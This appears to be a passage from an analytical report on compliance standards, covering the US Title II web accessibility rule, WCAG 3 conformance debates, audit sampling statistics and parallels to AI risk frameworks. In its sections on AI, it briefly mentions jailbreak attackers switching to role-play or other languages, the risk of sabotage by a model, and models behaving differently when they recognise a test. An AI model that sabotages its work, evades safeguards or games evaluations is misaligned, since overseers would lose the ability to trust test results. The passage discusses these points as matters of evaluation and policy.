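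For example, a town with a budget of a few thousand dollars might not have to make its historical society's whole archive of handwritten journals accessible at short notice. That could change if the town's income grows or the technology becomes cheaper. A library that runs a children's art contest does not have to change the colours of the lettering in the pictures, but it still has to find a way for blind visitors to take part. Commenters asked for firmer rules, such as a presumption that documents of 300 pages or more are exempt. The Department refused because the answer depends on the public body, the time and the circumstances.

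Few commenters wanted the rule to require perfection. The Department accepted that websites change far more often than buildings, and that an update to one part of a site can break another. It also worried about lawsuits, since anyone with an automated checker can find technical failures that have harmed nobody. Disability organisations, trade groups and governments all supported a test based on access.

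The Department also rejected two alternatives that would have measured the organisation instead of its website. One would have treated a public body as compliant if it had good policies for testing and repair and followed them. Commenters disagreed about what those policies should be, and their proposed testing intervals ranged from 30 days to five years. The Department therefore saw no sufficient justification for prescribing any particular set of policies. It added that a body could comply through its policies alone while its website remained inaccessible. The other alternative would have assessed "organisational maturity", meaning whether a body has the staff and procedures to produce accessible content consistently. The Department knew of no data showing that more mature organisations conform to WCAG more reliably, and a company that had developed a maturity model advised against using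 it this way.

The minimal-impact rule handles the benefits form correctly where a percentage does not. But it is a defence for individual failures, so a large site cannot use it to establish that it has done enough overall. The Department expects it to apply only in rare circumstances, after a detailed analysis of each alleged failure. A county with 4,000 small faults cannot get them all certified as minimal and can only defend each one that somebody challenges. Its staff may find it cheaper to correct a contrast ratio of 4.45:1 than to prove that it is harmless. As the Department states plainly, the only option for a county that wants certainty is to conform fully to WCAG 2.1 Level AA.

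### WCAG 3's search for a graded model

W3C has tried to build a tolerance into the technical standard itself. The first public draft of WCAG 3 (W3C, 2021) replaced pass and fail with ratings from 0 to 4. For headings, a page earned a 4 if 96 to 100 percent of the expected headings were present and accurate, a 3 if 81 to 95 percent were, and lower ratings for lower percentages. To reach Bronze, the lowest level, content needed an overall score of at least 3.5. A site could qualify with a 4 on half its ratings and a 3 on the rest.

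Two safeguards addressed the weaknesses of a percentage. The content also had to score at least 3.5 in every functional category, such as vision or hearing, so a site could not use good headings to make up for bad captions. And any "critical error", one that would stop someone completing a process, ruled out Bronze whatever the score, so the benefits form would have failed. The draft allowed minor faults elsewhere on the site, and W3C asked the public whether this would encourage owners by making conformance achievable or remove their reason to improve.

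Later drafts dropped the ratings and divided the provisions into three kinds, which the current draft keeps:

- **Core requirements** cover what people need in order to perceive and operate content at all, such as text alternatives and captions, and protection from immediate physical harm.
- **Supplemental requirements** go further. Some are stricter versions of core requirements, and others are there because they would be disproportionately burdensome to require of everyone.
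- **Assertions** are an organisation's own statements about its procedures. They cannot replace a core requirement, and organisations do not have to publish supporting evidence.

In March 2026 the draft brought back Bronze, Silver and Gold. Bronze required meeting every core requirement and a share of the other provisions. The vendor ADA Compliance Pros counted 92 core requirements, and W3C had not yet decided how large the share would be.

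Vanderheiden (2025) had already objected to this design in *Comments on new conformance section*, arguing that a list from which owners may pick a certain share consists of "optional requirements", a contradiction in terms. If a site can skip any one item and still conform, none of them is essential. Accessibility laws rest on civil rights, and a law can forbid discrimination but has no basis for demanding a certain amount of effort. Vanderheiden also wanted no levels within the core, since a site that misses part of the minimum has not met the minimum. Some companies had told W3C that they could not make public assertions for legal reasons, so they could never conform to a standard that required assertions.

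In the comments, Vanderheiden did not deny that every site has bugs, but left that problem to regulators, who can decide how serious a bug may be and how quickly the owner must repair it. In Vanderheiden's view, W3C should provide a way to measure accessibility and let others decide what result is acceptable.

The working group spent two days on the question in May 2026. One proposal would have required perfection only on "essential paths", the sequences of pages that people need most, and allowed some failures elsewhere. Supporters said that requiring everything everywhere had not worked, and that most owners will never check a whole site. Vanderheiden replied with cases in which owners had chosen the paths badly. In one, the essential path left out the advertisements, and disabled shoppers missed the discounts in them. In another, a US state treated only its pages about disability services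 as necessary, although disabled people need its other pages too. A straw poll on continuing with essential paths split almost evenly.

Small teams then tried to sort provisions by importance. One team rated each provision by how much different groups of disabled people need it, how much harm a failure does, and how much of a burden compliance is for authors. W3C's minutes of 16 June show that the scores depended heavily on the formula. With weights that favoured users over authors, a provision on adjusting sound that shifts position scored 26, and one on allowing people to copy text scored 21. After a further adjustment for needs that are critical to a single group, the scores were 53 and 39. These were trial ratings, but members also objected to the method. Shifting sound may be a small annoyance in one app and block a person's work in another, so a single score cannot be right for both.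 Others warned that disability groups would see the numbers as a ranking of whose needs mattered more.

The group also debated a score that would show an organisation's progress towards conformance. In July the chairs asked members whether scoring should be part of the conformance rules. One answered that it must be, five that it should be, eleven that it should not be and two that it must not be. Vanderheiden argued that any tolerance lowers the requirement, so a rule of 5 with a tolerance of half a point is a rule of 4.5. A chair replied that the proposal was different because it would allow errors in proportion to the amount of content.

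The distinction matters, but it does not favour the proposal. Lowering a contrast threshold from 4.5:1 to 4.45:1 slightly reduces the contrast required of every piece of text, whereas allowing one piece in a hundred to fail lets an owner publish a warning that nobody with low vision can read.

Another member had found standards in other fields, including transport and software security, that classify errors by severity and allow a percentage of the milder ones. Vanderheiden replied that such standards depend on an enforcement agency, which W3C is not. By 28 July, according to W3C (2026), most members leaned towards putting scoring into advisory documents.

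The September 2026 draft is close to what Vanderheiden asked for. It has one conformance level, and a site reaches it only by meeting every core requirement. W3C moved all the grading into a separate, advisory section on reporting. Each core requirement gets a tag for the worst that could happen if a site fails it: physical harm, risk (such as financial, medical or legal), barrier (a person cannot continue) or friction (a person can continue with difficulty). The tags produce six cumulative tiers.

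| Reporting tier | What a site must meet |
|---|---|
| 1. Avoid physical harm | Core requirements tagged physical harm or risk |
| 2. Foundational access | Also those tagged barrier |
| 3. Conformance | Also those tagged friction, which completes the core |
| 4. Bronze | Also some supplemental requirements and assertions about content |
| 5. Silver | Also a larger number of these |
| 6. Gold | Also some assertions about the organisation |

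W3C has not yet set the numbers for the top three tiers. It suggests that regulators might require Silver of organisations above a certain size. Its draft also presents an alternative in which the tags would produce a score both below and above conformance, and Bronze, Silver and Gold would be awards given after conformance is reached. W3C is asking the public which approach is better.

The tiers give an owner something to finish on the way to conformance, and a regulator could set an early deadline for tier 1 and a later one for tier 3. But each tier is still all-or-nothing. If tier 1 turned out to contain ten requirements, a site of 100 pages with an error rate of one in a thousand would have a 37 percent chance of reaching it. Conformance would also become harder. With 92 core requirements and a 99 percent success rate on each, a page would have a 40 percent chance of conforming, compared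 with 60.5 percent under WCAG 2.1. The tags also apply to requirements rather than individual failures, so a missing text alternative carries the same tag on a checkout button as on a photograph that has little to do with the page, although W3C is exploring ways to adjust for this.

Vanderheiden's division of labour works if regulators do their part. A member of the W3C group who works with government regulators said in July that they can already enforce accessibility under WCAG 2's all-or-nothing model. The Justice Department did its part with the minimal-impact rule. But the department points out that states such as Florida, Illinois and Massachusetts require a technical standard without specifying how to measure compliance, which amounts to demanding 100 percent. Another member of the group worried that Belgium, Colombia, Japan and the United States might each write a different tolerance,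 and that a company selling in all four would have to track them.

### Acceptable risk in AI frameworks

Under the approach California and New York have chosen for AI, a developer complies by publishing policies and following them. The Justice Department rejected that approach for websites, which it could do because it had WCAG to use instead. No comparable list of requirements exists for a safe AI model, so the developers' own documents have to define how much failure is allowed.

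The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), which developers can sign as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, has rules for how they set their risk tolerance. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires developers to define measurable tiers for risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The tiers are usually based on what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and hold back a model whose risk is not acceptable. The Code does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could follow it and set different limits.

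Three leading laboratories described in words how much risk they would accept. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with a high level of dangerous capability. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gives no figure for the acceptable likelihood of such harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and leaves an internal governance body to decide whether the argument is adequate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, required safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial report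 that described the risk of sabotage by one of its models as very low but not negligible.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This has the same weakness as "best meets", because the level of safety depends partly on what others are willing to sell.

Regulators could in principle set a numerical limit on failure. In aviation, they accept a catastrophic failure only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can use that figure because they know how often pumps and sensors fail and can combine the rates. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a language model whose users are trying to make it misbehave. A developer that had to prove a one-in-a-million risk would struggle to justify its calculation, as the Justice Department did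 with its percentage formula.

The figures that developers can measure more easily resemble the French score and have the same flaw. A safeguard that blocks 99.9 percent of harmful requests lets through 1,000 of every million. That may be tolerable if the requests are for insults, but if one of them yields a working method for making a pathogen, the percentage is irrelevant, just as a score of 98 percent is irrelevant to the person who cannot submit the benefits form. A limit on expected harm would be closer to the minimal-impact rule, because it accounts for what a failure does to people.

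AI regulators could borrow parts of the Title II rule before anyone sets a numerical limit on acceptable failure. They could put the burden of proof on the developer, require a named senior official to sign the reasons for accepting a risk, and state in advance which evidence is too weak. Under the rule, a county cannot show that a fault is harmless by pointing out that nobody has complained. A lack of known incidents is the same kind of evidence for a developer's safeguards, and people who misuse a model have even less reason to report it.

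## Choosing a version and a deadline, and following up

Whoever writes a standard also has to decide which text is binding, when it takes effect, and who checks compliance. The Department of Justice took 14 years to settle these points for state and local government websites, and it reopened them four days before its first deadline.

### Fourteen years to a rule

In a 1996 letter to a US senator, the Department said that governments had to make their online communications accessible, but it did not name a technical standard. *NFB v. DOJ* (2026), the National Federation of the Blind's complaint in a lawsuit over the deadlines, cites the letter. The Department began work on a standard on 26 July 2010 with an advance notice, a document in which an agency asks for views before it drafts a rule. The notice covered both governments and businesses. In 2015 the Department split the two, and in 2016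 it issued a supplementary notice on governments alone. It withdrew both notices in December 2017, saying it was considering whether specific web standards were "necessary and appropriate". It issued a proposed rule for governments in August 2023 and a final rule in April 2024. It has not proposed a rule for businesses.

At each step the Department of Justice suggested a compliance period and asked the public about it. It describes the answers in its 2026 rule.

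| Year | Document | Time allowed after the final rule | Range that commenters asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Advance notice | Six months to two years | None to five years |
| 2016 | Supplementary notice | Two to three years | None to ten years |
| 2023 | Proposed rule | Two years, or three for small governments | Six months to six years |
| 2024 | Final rule | The same | |
| 2026 | Interim final rule | Three years, or four for small governments | |

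Around 950 comments over 13 years did not bring the two sides closer to agreement. Disabled people wanted short compliance periods because the ADA already required access, and governments wanted long ones because they lacked money and staff. In 2024 the Department reasoned that a shorter period would raise costs and a longer one would prolong people's exclusion, so it kept the dates it had proposed. It had considered and rejected three-year and four-year periods in both 2023 and 2024, but adopted them in 2026.

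The version of WCAG was easier to choose. Many advocates asked for WCAG 2.2, which came out two months after the proposal and does more for people with some cognitive disabilities. The Department kept version 2.1, which it considered the best balance for governments and web developers. It also stated that later versions would not enter the rule automatically, and it linked to the exact June 2018 text.

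### The extension of April 2026

Governments with a population of 50,000 or more were due to comply by 24 April 2026. On 20 April, the Department postponed that deadline and the later one for smaller governments by a year, to April 2027 and April 2028. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it, and argued that it had no time to take comments first.

The Department's evidence consisted mostly of letters. Associations of universities had asked for a delay or more information. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small organisations' interests within the federal government, thought the Department had underestimated the costs for small towns. A member of Congress warned that no software could reliably make scientific and mathematical material accessible at scale. One association of schools surveyed 60 members and found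 that many districts would have to hire staff. Another feared that schools would rush into box-checking. The Department also thought it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments.

The Department reasoned that generative AI could not yet repair old pages reliably, so governments had to do more manual work than it had expected. It also noted that governments were using AI to produce new pages, some of them inaccessible. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of Counties, 60 percent of respondents used generative AI at least monthly. Image generators typically supply no text alternative. The National Federation of the Blind replied in its complaint that such inaccessible content was a reason to have a standard, since a person can write the missing text without special equipment.

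The Department estimated that the delay would save governments $2.775 billion over ten years, in present value at a discount rate of 7 percent. Its table shows where the money comes from. About $1.04 billion is the gain from paying the large first-year bill a year later. The other $1.74 billion is one year of running costs that governments never pay, because for that year they do not have to keep their sites accessible. (The Department's explanation describes this as the tenth year's costs dropping out, but in its table the year that disappears is the second.)

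The estimate has two weaknesses. It assumes that governments spend nothing in the first year, even though the larger ones had been given two years to prepare and were four days from their deadline. It also leaves out what disabled people lose, which the Department could not quantify. In 2024 the Department estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $1.5 to $1.9 billion a year under the original deadlines and by $1.3 billion under longer ones. In 2026 it preferred the $1.3 billion figure because it no longer believed governments would finish on time.

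### Whether an explanation can change a pinned standard

The Department's most unusual argument was that hyperlinks could change what the 2024 rule requires. The rule uses the fixed WCAG 2.1 text of 5 June 2018, but that text links to explanatory pages that W3C continues to edit. The Department wrote that these pages "alter the requirements of WCAG 2.1" and called the result "untenable", because governments might be liable under requirements that could change without notice.

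A careful county web manager could reasonably wonder which pages set out what the rule requires. The link in the rule leads to a page with a banner that reads "This version is outdated!" and points to a newer text. Criterion 1.1.1, on text alternatives, links to two explanatory pages that W3C last updated in September 2025. The contrast criterion leads, in a few more clicks, to a page about WCAG 2.2, which the rule does not require.

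But the explanations cannot change what the pinned text requires. W3C could rewrite every page explaining the 4.5:1 contrast ratio, and the threshold in the 2018 document would stay the same. The National Federation of the Blind made this point in its complaint, citing the rule's statement that it requires the June 2018 version. The Department's treatment of criterion 4.1.1, which W3C has since retired, supports the same conclusion. The Department lists a failure of that criterion among those that the minimal-impact rule might excuse, which would be unnecessary if W3C's later decisions changed the pinned text.

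The Department has a better case where a criterion depends on judgement. An auditor deciding whether the text "mountain" serves the equivalent purpose of a hotel's photograph will probably look at W3C's explanation. If W3C adds an example that calls for more detail, the auditor may fail a page that passed the year before, even though the criterion's wording has not changed. Every rule with open-ended wording undergoes such shifts in interpretation. Courts shift the meaning of "equally effective communication" each time they decide a case, and the ADA's general duty gives governments less warning than W3C's pages do.

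Government agencies also edit their own explanations. The Department's guide to the rule, *State and Local Governments* (2026), is dated 8 January 2025 but now contains the deadlines set in April 2026. The interim rule moved the deadlines, and the Department updated the guide to match.

The interim rule only delays the two dates, so the same links will still lead to the same changing pages on 26 April 2027. The Department could have solved this problem without moving the dates, by adding a sentence saying that only the 2018 text is binding or by publishing a dated copy of the explanations for auditors to use.

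### The argument from impossibility

The Department also relied on the legal maxim "no one is bound to do what is impossible", citing an 1884 Supreme Court case and Justinian's *Digest*. It reasoned that governments could not meet the deadlines, so the law should not expose them to lawsuits for missing them.

The rule already excuses undue burdens, and the Department accepted that a government might win with this defence. But it said that documenting the defence, and perhaps arguing it in court, would take time that governments could better spend repairing websites. The complaint calls this illogical because a government has to work out whether a defence applies before it plans its repairs, and will have to do so before the 2027 deadline just as it did before the 2026 one.

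The letters more often describe the duties as expensive than as impossible. The universities' associations, for example, wrote that their institutions were preparing to comply. The National Association of Counties told the government in March 2026 that costs had exceeded counties' budgets, but also that the Department's 2024 cost estimate had been accurate or too high. That letter drew on responses from only 18 of the more than 3,000 counties the association represents.

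Whether an extra year helps depends on why compliance is difficult. A county with 2,000 inaccessible forms and two web staff can repair more of them by April 2027. Better software may help with scientific material, though the Department can't know whether it will arrive within the year. But a government that must show that a large site has no faults, when its pages change every day, will be in the same position in 2027 as in 2026. If the maxim excuses governments from that duty, it excuses them permanently, and the remedy would be a defined tolerance for faults rather than a later deadline.

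### The reply from disability groups

The National Federation of the Blind, the largest organisation of blind people in the United States, answered within ten days. Its *Comments in response to the Interim Final Rule regarding ADA Title II* (2026) points out that WCAG 2.1 dates from 2018 and that the Department proposed it in August 2023, so governments had almost three years to learn it. The Department had already been writing the same standard into its settlements. The rule also exempts a lot of older material, so governments can concentrate on new pages, which are the cheapest to make accessible. In the Federation's view, a year's delay adds to the backlog because governments will publish another year of inaccessible pages.

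Some of its points are weaker. The Federation answered the Department's argument that compliance was impossible with another maxim, that ignorance of the law is no defence, which does not address impossibility. It also asserted that thousands of organisations, including many state and local governments, "have already achieved compliance", without saying who had checked them or how. That claim needs evidence, because it is hard to show that even one large site has no faults. Neither side produced an audit of government websites.

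The Federation's answer on lawsuits is more persuasive. The Department wanted to spare governments litigation, but people already sue over inaccessible websites under the ADA itself. They filed 3,117 such cases against businesses in federal courts in 2025, although no technical rule for businesses exists. The Department agrees that governments must keep their online services accessible whatever the compliance date. During the extra year, a county therefore still has the older duty to communicate "as effectively" with disabled people as with others. The delay makes its position more uncertain, because it loses the definite list of criteria and cannot count on the rule's exemptions, such as the one for old documents like the parade flyer.

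### The health department and the lawsuit

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had issued a parallel rule in May 2024 for organisations that receive its funding, such as hospitals and clinics, which also required WCAG 2.1 Level AA. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), published on the day of the first deadline, moved the date for recipients with 15 or more employees from 11 May 2026 to 11 May 2027, and the date for smaller recipients from 10 May 2027 to 10 May 2028.

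HHS added its own argument. It expected so many recipients to claim undue burden that an unknown number would not conform and, for some time, would not know how much they had to do. A duty with a case-by-case exception does create this problem, and it will remain in May 2027 unless HHS uses the year to define the exception more closely or recipients use it to do the work of conforming.

The National Federation of the Blind sued both departments in a federal court in Maryland on 21 May 2026. It argues that they broke rulemaking law by skipping public comment without good cause, since the main letters they relied on were almost a year old and raised problems that both had weighed in 2024. It also argues that they gave too little weight to the harm from the delays. For instance, the larger governments' deadline would not be in force during the November 2026 midterm elections, when blind voters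 would need registration pages and candidate information. According to Jenkins and Vu (2026), lawyers who advise organisations covered by the ADA, the Federation wants the court to set aside both delays and order the departments to enforce the original dates.

The case was still pending on 10 November 2026, according to Accessibility.com's *Title II Accessibility*, and the Federation had asked for judgment without a trial. If it wins in full, the larger governments will be bound by a deadline that has already passed.

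Others want the rule withdrawn entirely. In June 2026, the SBA Office of Advocacy argued in *Advocacy Recommends That DOJ Withdraw ADA Accessibility Rule for Small Governments* (2026) that the Department had no authority to issue it. The Office relied on the Supreme Court's decisions in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authority from Congress for rules of major significance. The Department says it plans further rulemaking on the substance of the 2024 rule and will consider proposing changes during the extension. If it does not, and if nothing justifies another delay, it expects to apply the rule on the new dates.

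A county therefore has to plan for three outcomes: the original deadline returns, the new one holds, or the requirements change. *Title II Accessibility* advises government lawyers to write a specific WCAG version and level into the public body's policy, with dates that the body chooses, and to prepare a short memo for each way the court might rule. A policy that promises only to comply "by the date in the rule" sets no deadline of its own, so its deadline changes whenever the rule's does.

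### A fixed version or the latest one

The dispute over links is a small example of a choice every author of a standard faces. A law can require one dated version of a standard or whichever version is current.

When a rule adopts a fixed version, a county can give a contractor the 2018 document and know that a court will apply the same words. But the fixed version becomes outdated. WCAG 2.1 was almost six years old when the Department adopted it and will be almost nine when the first deadline arrives. It lacks the nine criteria added in version 2.2 and still contains the one that W3C has retired. Section 508 is further behind, because it uses a text from 2008. Updating the version requires a new rulemaking, and the first one took 14 years.

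A law that requires the latest version of a standard stays current, but it lets the body that writes the standard change what the law requires. If the Title II rule had worked this way, W3C's members could have added duties for every county in the country by publishing a new version, with no public comment under US law and no time for counties to adapt. Within WCAG 2 the change would have been modest, because each version adds only a few criteria. With WCAG 3, a county that conformed to 2.1 could be entirely out of conformance as soon as the new version was published. HHS considered an evolving standard in 2024 and declined to adopt one.

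The US rule already allows some flexibility about the version it names, because it accepts equally accessible alternatives, so a county can build to WCAG 2.2. The 2018 text then works as a minimum, and its age hurts the disabled people whose governments do no more than it requires.

New standards could include a review date. A law might specify a dated version, require the agency to decide every three years whether to adopt the newer one, and give everyone a fixed period to adapt once it does. This keeps notice and public comment, and it prevents a version from staying in the law for 15 years through neglect. It would not have prevented the 2026 dispute, which began with an agency that wanted more time, but it would have separated the choice of version from the choice of deadline.

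### Who checks

Under Title II, disabled people do much of the checking. Anyone shut out by a government's inaccessible site can sue for an order to repair it and recover lawyers' fees. The Department of Justice gave these private lawsuits as a reason for changing the deadlines in the rule itself. A regulator that is the only enforcer can in effect postpone a deadline by announcing that it will not pursue anyone for a year, but such an announcement from the Department would not have bound private plaintiffs.

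A standard with no definable point of full compliance needs some tolerance for trivial faults. If a single regulator enforces the standard, it can ignore those faults. If thousands of people can sue, the tolerance has to be in the text, as the minimal-impact rule is, or each defendant has to argue for it separately.

Lawsuits also reveal little about a whole sector, because they cover only the sites that somebody chose to challenge. Both sides in the 2026 dispute lacked good sector-wide data. The departments relied on letters and on surveys of 60 school association members and 18 counties to conclude that governments were not ready, and the other side only asserted that many were. An agency that sets a deadline could test a random sample of sites when it publishes the rule and again each year, using the same method. It could then tell whether governments were moving too slowly to finish in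 time, and whether the cause was a few hard tasks, such as old PDF files, or a general lack of effort.

Individual bodies can follow up on their own work in the same way. The Department's *State and Local Governments* sets out eleven steps, which include listing all their web content and apps, working out which items the rule exempts, deciding what to repair first and checking vendors' contracts. *Title II Accessibility* adds a list of outstanding repairs, with a named person and a date for each, and records of progress. A body that keeps such a list can show a court what it knew, when it knew it and what it did next, even though it cannot prove that its site has no faults.

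### Versions and dates in AI rules

The EU's AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which changes over time and is harder to follow than any of W3C's links because it has no address, version number or publication date. A company that tests its CV-ranking software in March cannot look up whether the state of the art has changed by September. It can protect itself by keeping a dated record of the methods it considered and why it chose the ones it used, so that a regulator can judge the decision by what people knew at the time.

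Some laws, such as California's SB 53, bind developers to their own safety frameworks, which they can revise. An auditor checking whether a developer kept its promises must first establish which version applied on the day the company released the model. Because the developer controls the text, the auditor should keep dated copies instead of relying on the company's website.

Like the US delay, the EU's postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems gives organisations more time before a demanding duty applies. A county waiting for April 2027 can use that time to work through the full list of criteria, which it has had since 2018, unless the Department changes the list. A company preparing for Article 15 has no such list, only the word "appropriate". Extra time will help that company only if somebody uses it to settle what the word means for software like its own.

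## Testing when samples miss faults and experts disagree

After lawmakers choose a standard, a version and a deadline, someone still has to check whether a particular website or AI system meets the standard. Testers see only part of a large system, and two experts who look at the same part often reach different verdicts. Accessibility researchers measured both problems on websites more than ten years ago, and AI researchers are now measuring them on language models.

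### A web audit, step by step

W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026) divides an audit into five steps and adds no requirements to WCAG itself. Suppose an auditor applies it to a county website with 50,000 pages.

The auditor and the county first set the scope. They can limit the audit to one self-contained area, such as the library, but then everything in that area is in scope, including content from outside suppliers and shared pages such as the legal notice. The county cannot leave out a payment form just because it is awkward. The auditor and the county also choose a conformance level, usually AA, and list the browsers and assistive programs that the site has to work with, since WCAG does not name any.

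Next the auditor explores the site and lists the pages that every other page links to, the tasks people come to do (such as paying property tax), the types of page, the technologies in use, and any pages that matter especially to disabled people.

In the third step, the auditor picks pages that together cover everything on those lists. W3C calls these pages the structured sample. The auditor then adds randomly chosen pages, equal in number to 10 percent of the structured sample. If any chosen page is part of a process, such as a form with several pages, the auditor adds all the pages in that process.

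The auditor then checks every sampled page against the chosen level and works through each process, entering data and triggering error messages. A header that appears on every page needs checking only once. Next, the auditor compares the structured sample with the random one. If the random pages contain a kind of content or fault that the structured pages did not, the structured sample was not representative, and the auditor adds pages and repeats the comparison until nothing new turns up.

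The audit ends with a report that gives at least one example for each criterion the site fails. W3C also recommends keeping copies of the pages and a record of the software used, in case somebody disputes the findings. In a repeat audit, the auditor usually replaces about half of the sample to widen the coverage and keeps the rest so that the results can be compared.

### What a clean sample leaves open

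Suppose all 88 pages pass. The structured sample is good evidence about templates, because testing one page of each type will probably catch a template fault that affects thousands of others. But the auditor chose those 80 pages by judgement, so nobody can calculate from them how many faulty pages remain elsewhere. Hambley, Yesilada and colleagues criticised the first version of the method for this in *Optimising the website accessibility conformance evaluation methodology* (2022), and under version 2.0 auditors still choose most of the sample by judgement.

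The random pages do support a calculation. Let *p* be the share of pages with a fault. The chance that *n* random pages are all clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who has seen no faults can ask how large *p* could be before a clean result would have been surprising. The usual threshold for "surprising" is a chance below 5 percent, so the limit is the *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly equal to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3 and

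*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. After 3,000, it could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or about 50 faulty pages on the county's site. The approximation is too rough for a sample of eight pages, where the exact limit is 31 percent. An audit that finds no faults on eight random pages is therefore compatible with faults on more than 15,000 of the county's pages.

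Comparing the two samples is also a weaker check than it sounds. If a kind of fault occurs on one page in twenty, eight random pages will miss it about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. It applies only to a run with no failures. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 / *n*. A team that finds one failure, repairs it and reports the other 2,999 trials as clean cannot claim the 0.1 percent limit without testing a fresh sample. Very low rates take many trials to demonstrate. To show that an AI system fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need three million clean trials.

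### Attackers and unrepresentative samples

The formula assumes that the trials are random draws from the situations the system will meet, but an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Suppose 3,000 ordinary harmful requests all fail to get past a model's safeguards, so that the failure rate could be up to 0.1 percent. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 more requests of the same kind would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But a competent attacker would switch to another kind of request, such as a role-playing scenario or an unusual language, on which the safeguards might fail nearly every time. The 3,000 trials put no limit on the failure rate for requests unlike those the testers sent. The UK AI Security Institute's success against every system it has tested fits this pattern.

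Even changes to a prompt much milder than an attack can affect safety test results. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), researchers gave models harmful requests in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two, and concluded that testing only one standard wording of each request understates how much the results depend on the wording.

A sample can also fail to match ordinary use, because visitors go to a few pages far more than to the rest. If 50 of the county's 50,000 pages have faults, a visitor who opened pages at random would rarely meet one, but if the tax form is among the 50, thousands of residents meet a fault every year. The bound on the share of faulty pages then greatly understates the share of visits that meet a fault. The auditor could fix this by drawing the random sample from the server's log of visits instead of a list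 of pages. An AI developer could draw test prompts from real conversations, though the results would still not match ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Experts who disagree about the same page

The formula also assumes that the tester notices every fault in the sample. If testers notice only a fraction *d* of the faults, the limit rises to 3 / (*d* × *n*), and several researchers have measured *d*.

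Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012), in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?*, tested W3C's belief that at least 80 percent of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on each criterion. They recruited 25 experienced evaluators and 27 students who had taken 14 hours of accessibility classes. Each person audited a Facebook group, a film's page on IMDb, Bloomberg's home page and an article in *Scientific American*, working alone with whatever tools they liked. The evaluators marked each of the 61 criteria in WCAG 2.0 as pass, fail or not applicable.

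The experienced evaluators almost never reached 80 percent agreement, averaging between 70 and 75 percent. Only five criteria reached 80 percent on all four pages, and nine reached it on none. Brajnik and colleagues put the experts' error rate at about 29 percent. The students agreed with each other as often as the experts did, but they were less accurate and took almost three hours on average, compared with less than two for the experts. Experience mainly helped people avoid false alarms. Combining the reports of two experienced evaluators who had worked separately gave the best results, but it still caught at most 76 percent of the real problems, with 24 percent false alarms.

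The researchers took the majority verdict of the experienced evaluators as the right answer, so an expert who spotted something the others had overlooked counted as wrong. This weakens the accuracy figures but not the agreement figures. In a blog post about the study, the researchers noted that evaluators might agree more if they discussed their findings, though nobody had tested this. The pages are long out of date, but all the criteria except one, which W3C has retired, are still in WCAG 2.2.

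The same researchers had got similar results in 2010 with 22 experts, who missed 32 percent of the real problems. With that miss rate, *d* is 0.68 and the limit after 3,000 clean trials is 0.15 percent instead of 0.1 percent. This small correction holds only if every kind of fault is equally likely to be noticed. If testers never notice some kind of fault, *d* is zero for that kind, and no number of clean trials limits how common it is.

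### What automated tools find

Some kinds of fault escape every tool. In 2017 the accessibility team of the UK's Government Digital Service built a page with 143 deliberate barriers in 19 categories and ran ten automated tools on it (*What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage*, 2017). Of these barriers, 42, or 29 percent, escaped all ten tools, including long passages in italics and links that only their colour set apart from the text. The best single tool found 37 percent of the barriers, and the highest score was 41 percent if prompts to check by hand also count. A popular tool from Google found 17 percent. The team later added three more tools, which found 28 or 29 percent each.

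The team knew the right answers because it had planted the barriers, whereas Brajnik and colleagues could only infer them from a vote. But the page was artificial. In the comments under the post, the accessibility specialist Steve Green objected that it had no date pickers, carousels or custom form controls, which caused many of the serious failures he met in practice, so the results made the tools look too good. Another commenter, Wilco Fiers, who helped lead a W3C group on testing rules, pointed out that a tool can always find more faults by raising more false alarms, which the test had not counted.

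This kind of comparison would suit the language models that developers now offer as auditors. WebAIM's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists two articles on the idea. A buyer can plant known faults on a copy of their site, including faults that take judgement to detect, such as a text alternative that is present but wrong. The number of faults the AI auditor misses gives a value for *d*, and the same run shows how many false alarms it raises on parts that have no faults.

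Automated tools are still useful for counting pages that do not conform, because failing one reliable automatic check is enough to rule out conformance. Every year WebAIM runs its tool, WAVE, on the home pages of the top million websites. In 2026 it detected WCAG failures on 95.9 percent of them. *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (2026), a post on a Spanish accessibility blog, quotes WebAIM's conclusion that the rate of full conformance was "certainly lower than 4.1%". The true rate could be much lower, because WebAIM (2019) estimated that software can detect only about a quarter of possible failures.

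| Year | Home pages with detected failures | Average errors per home page |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 |

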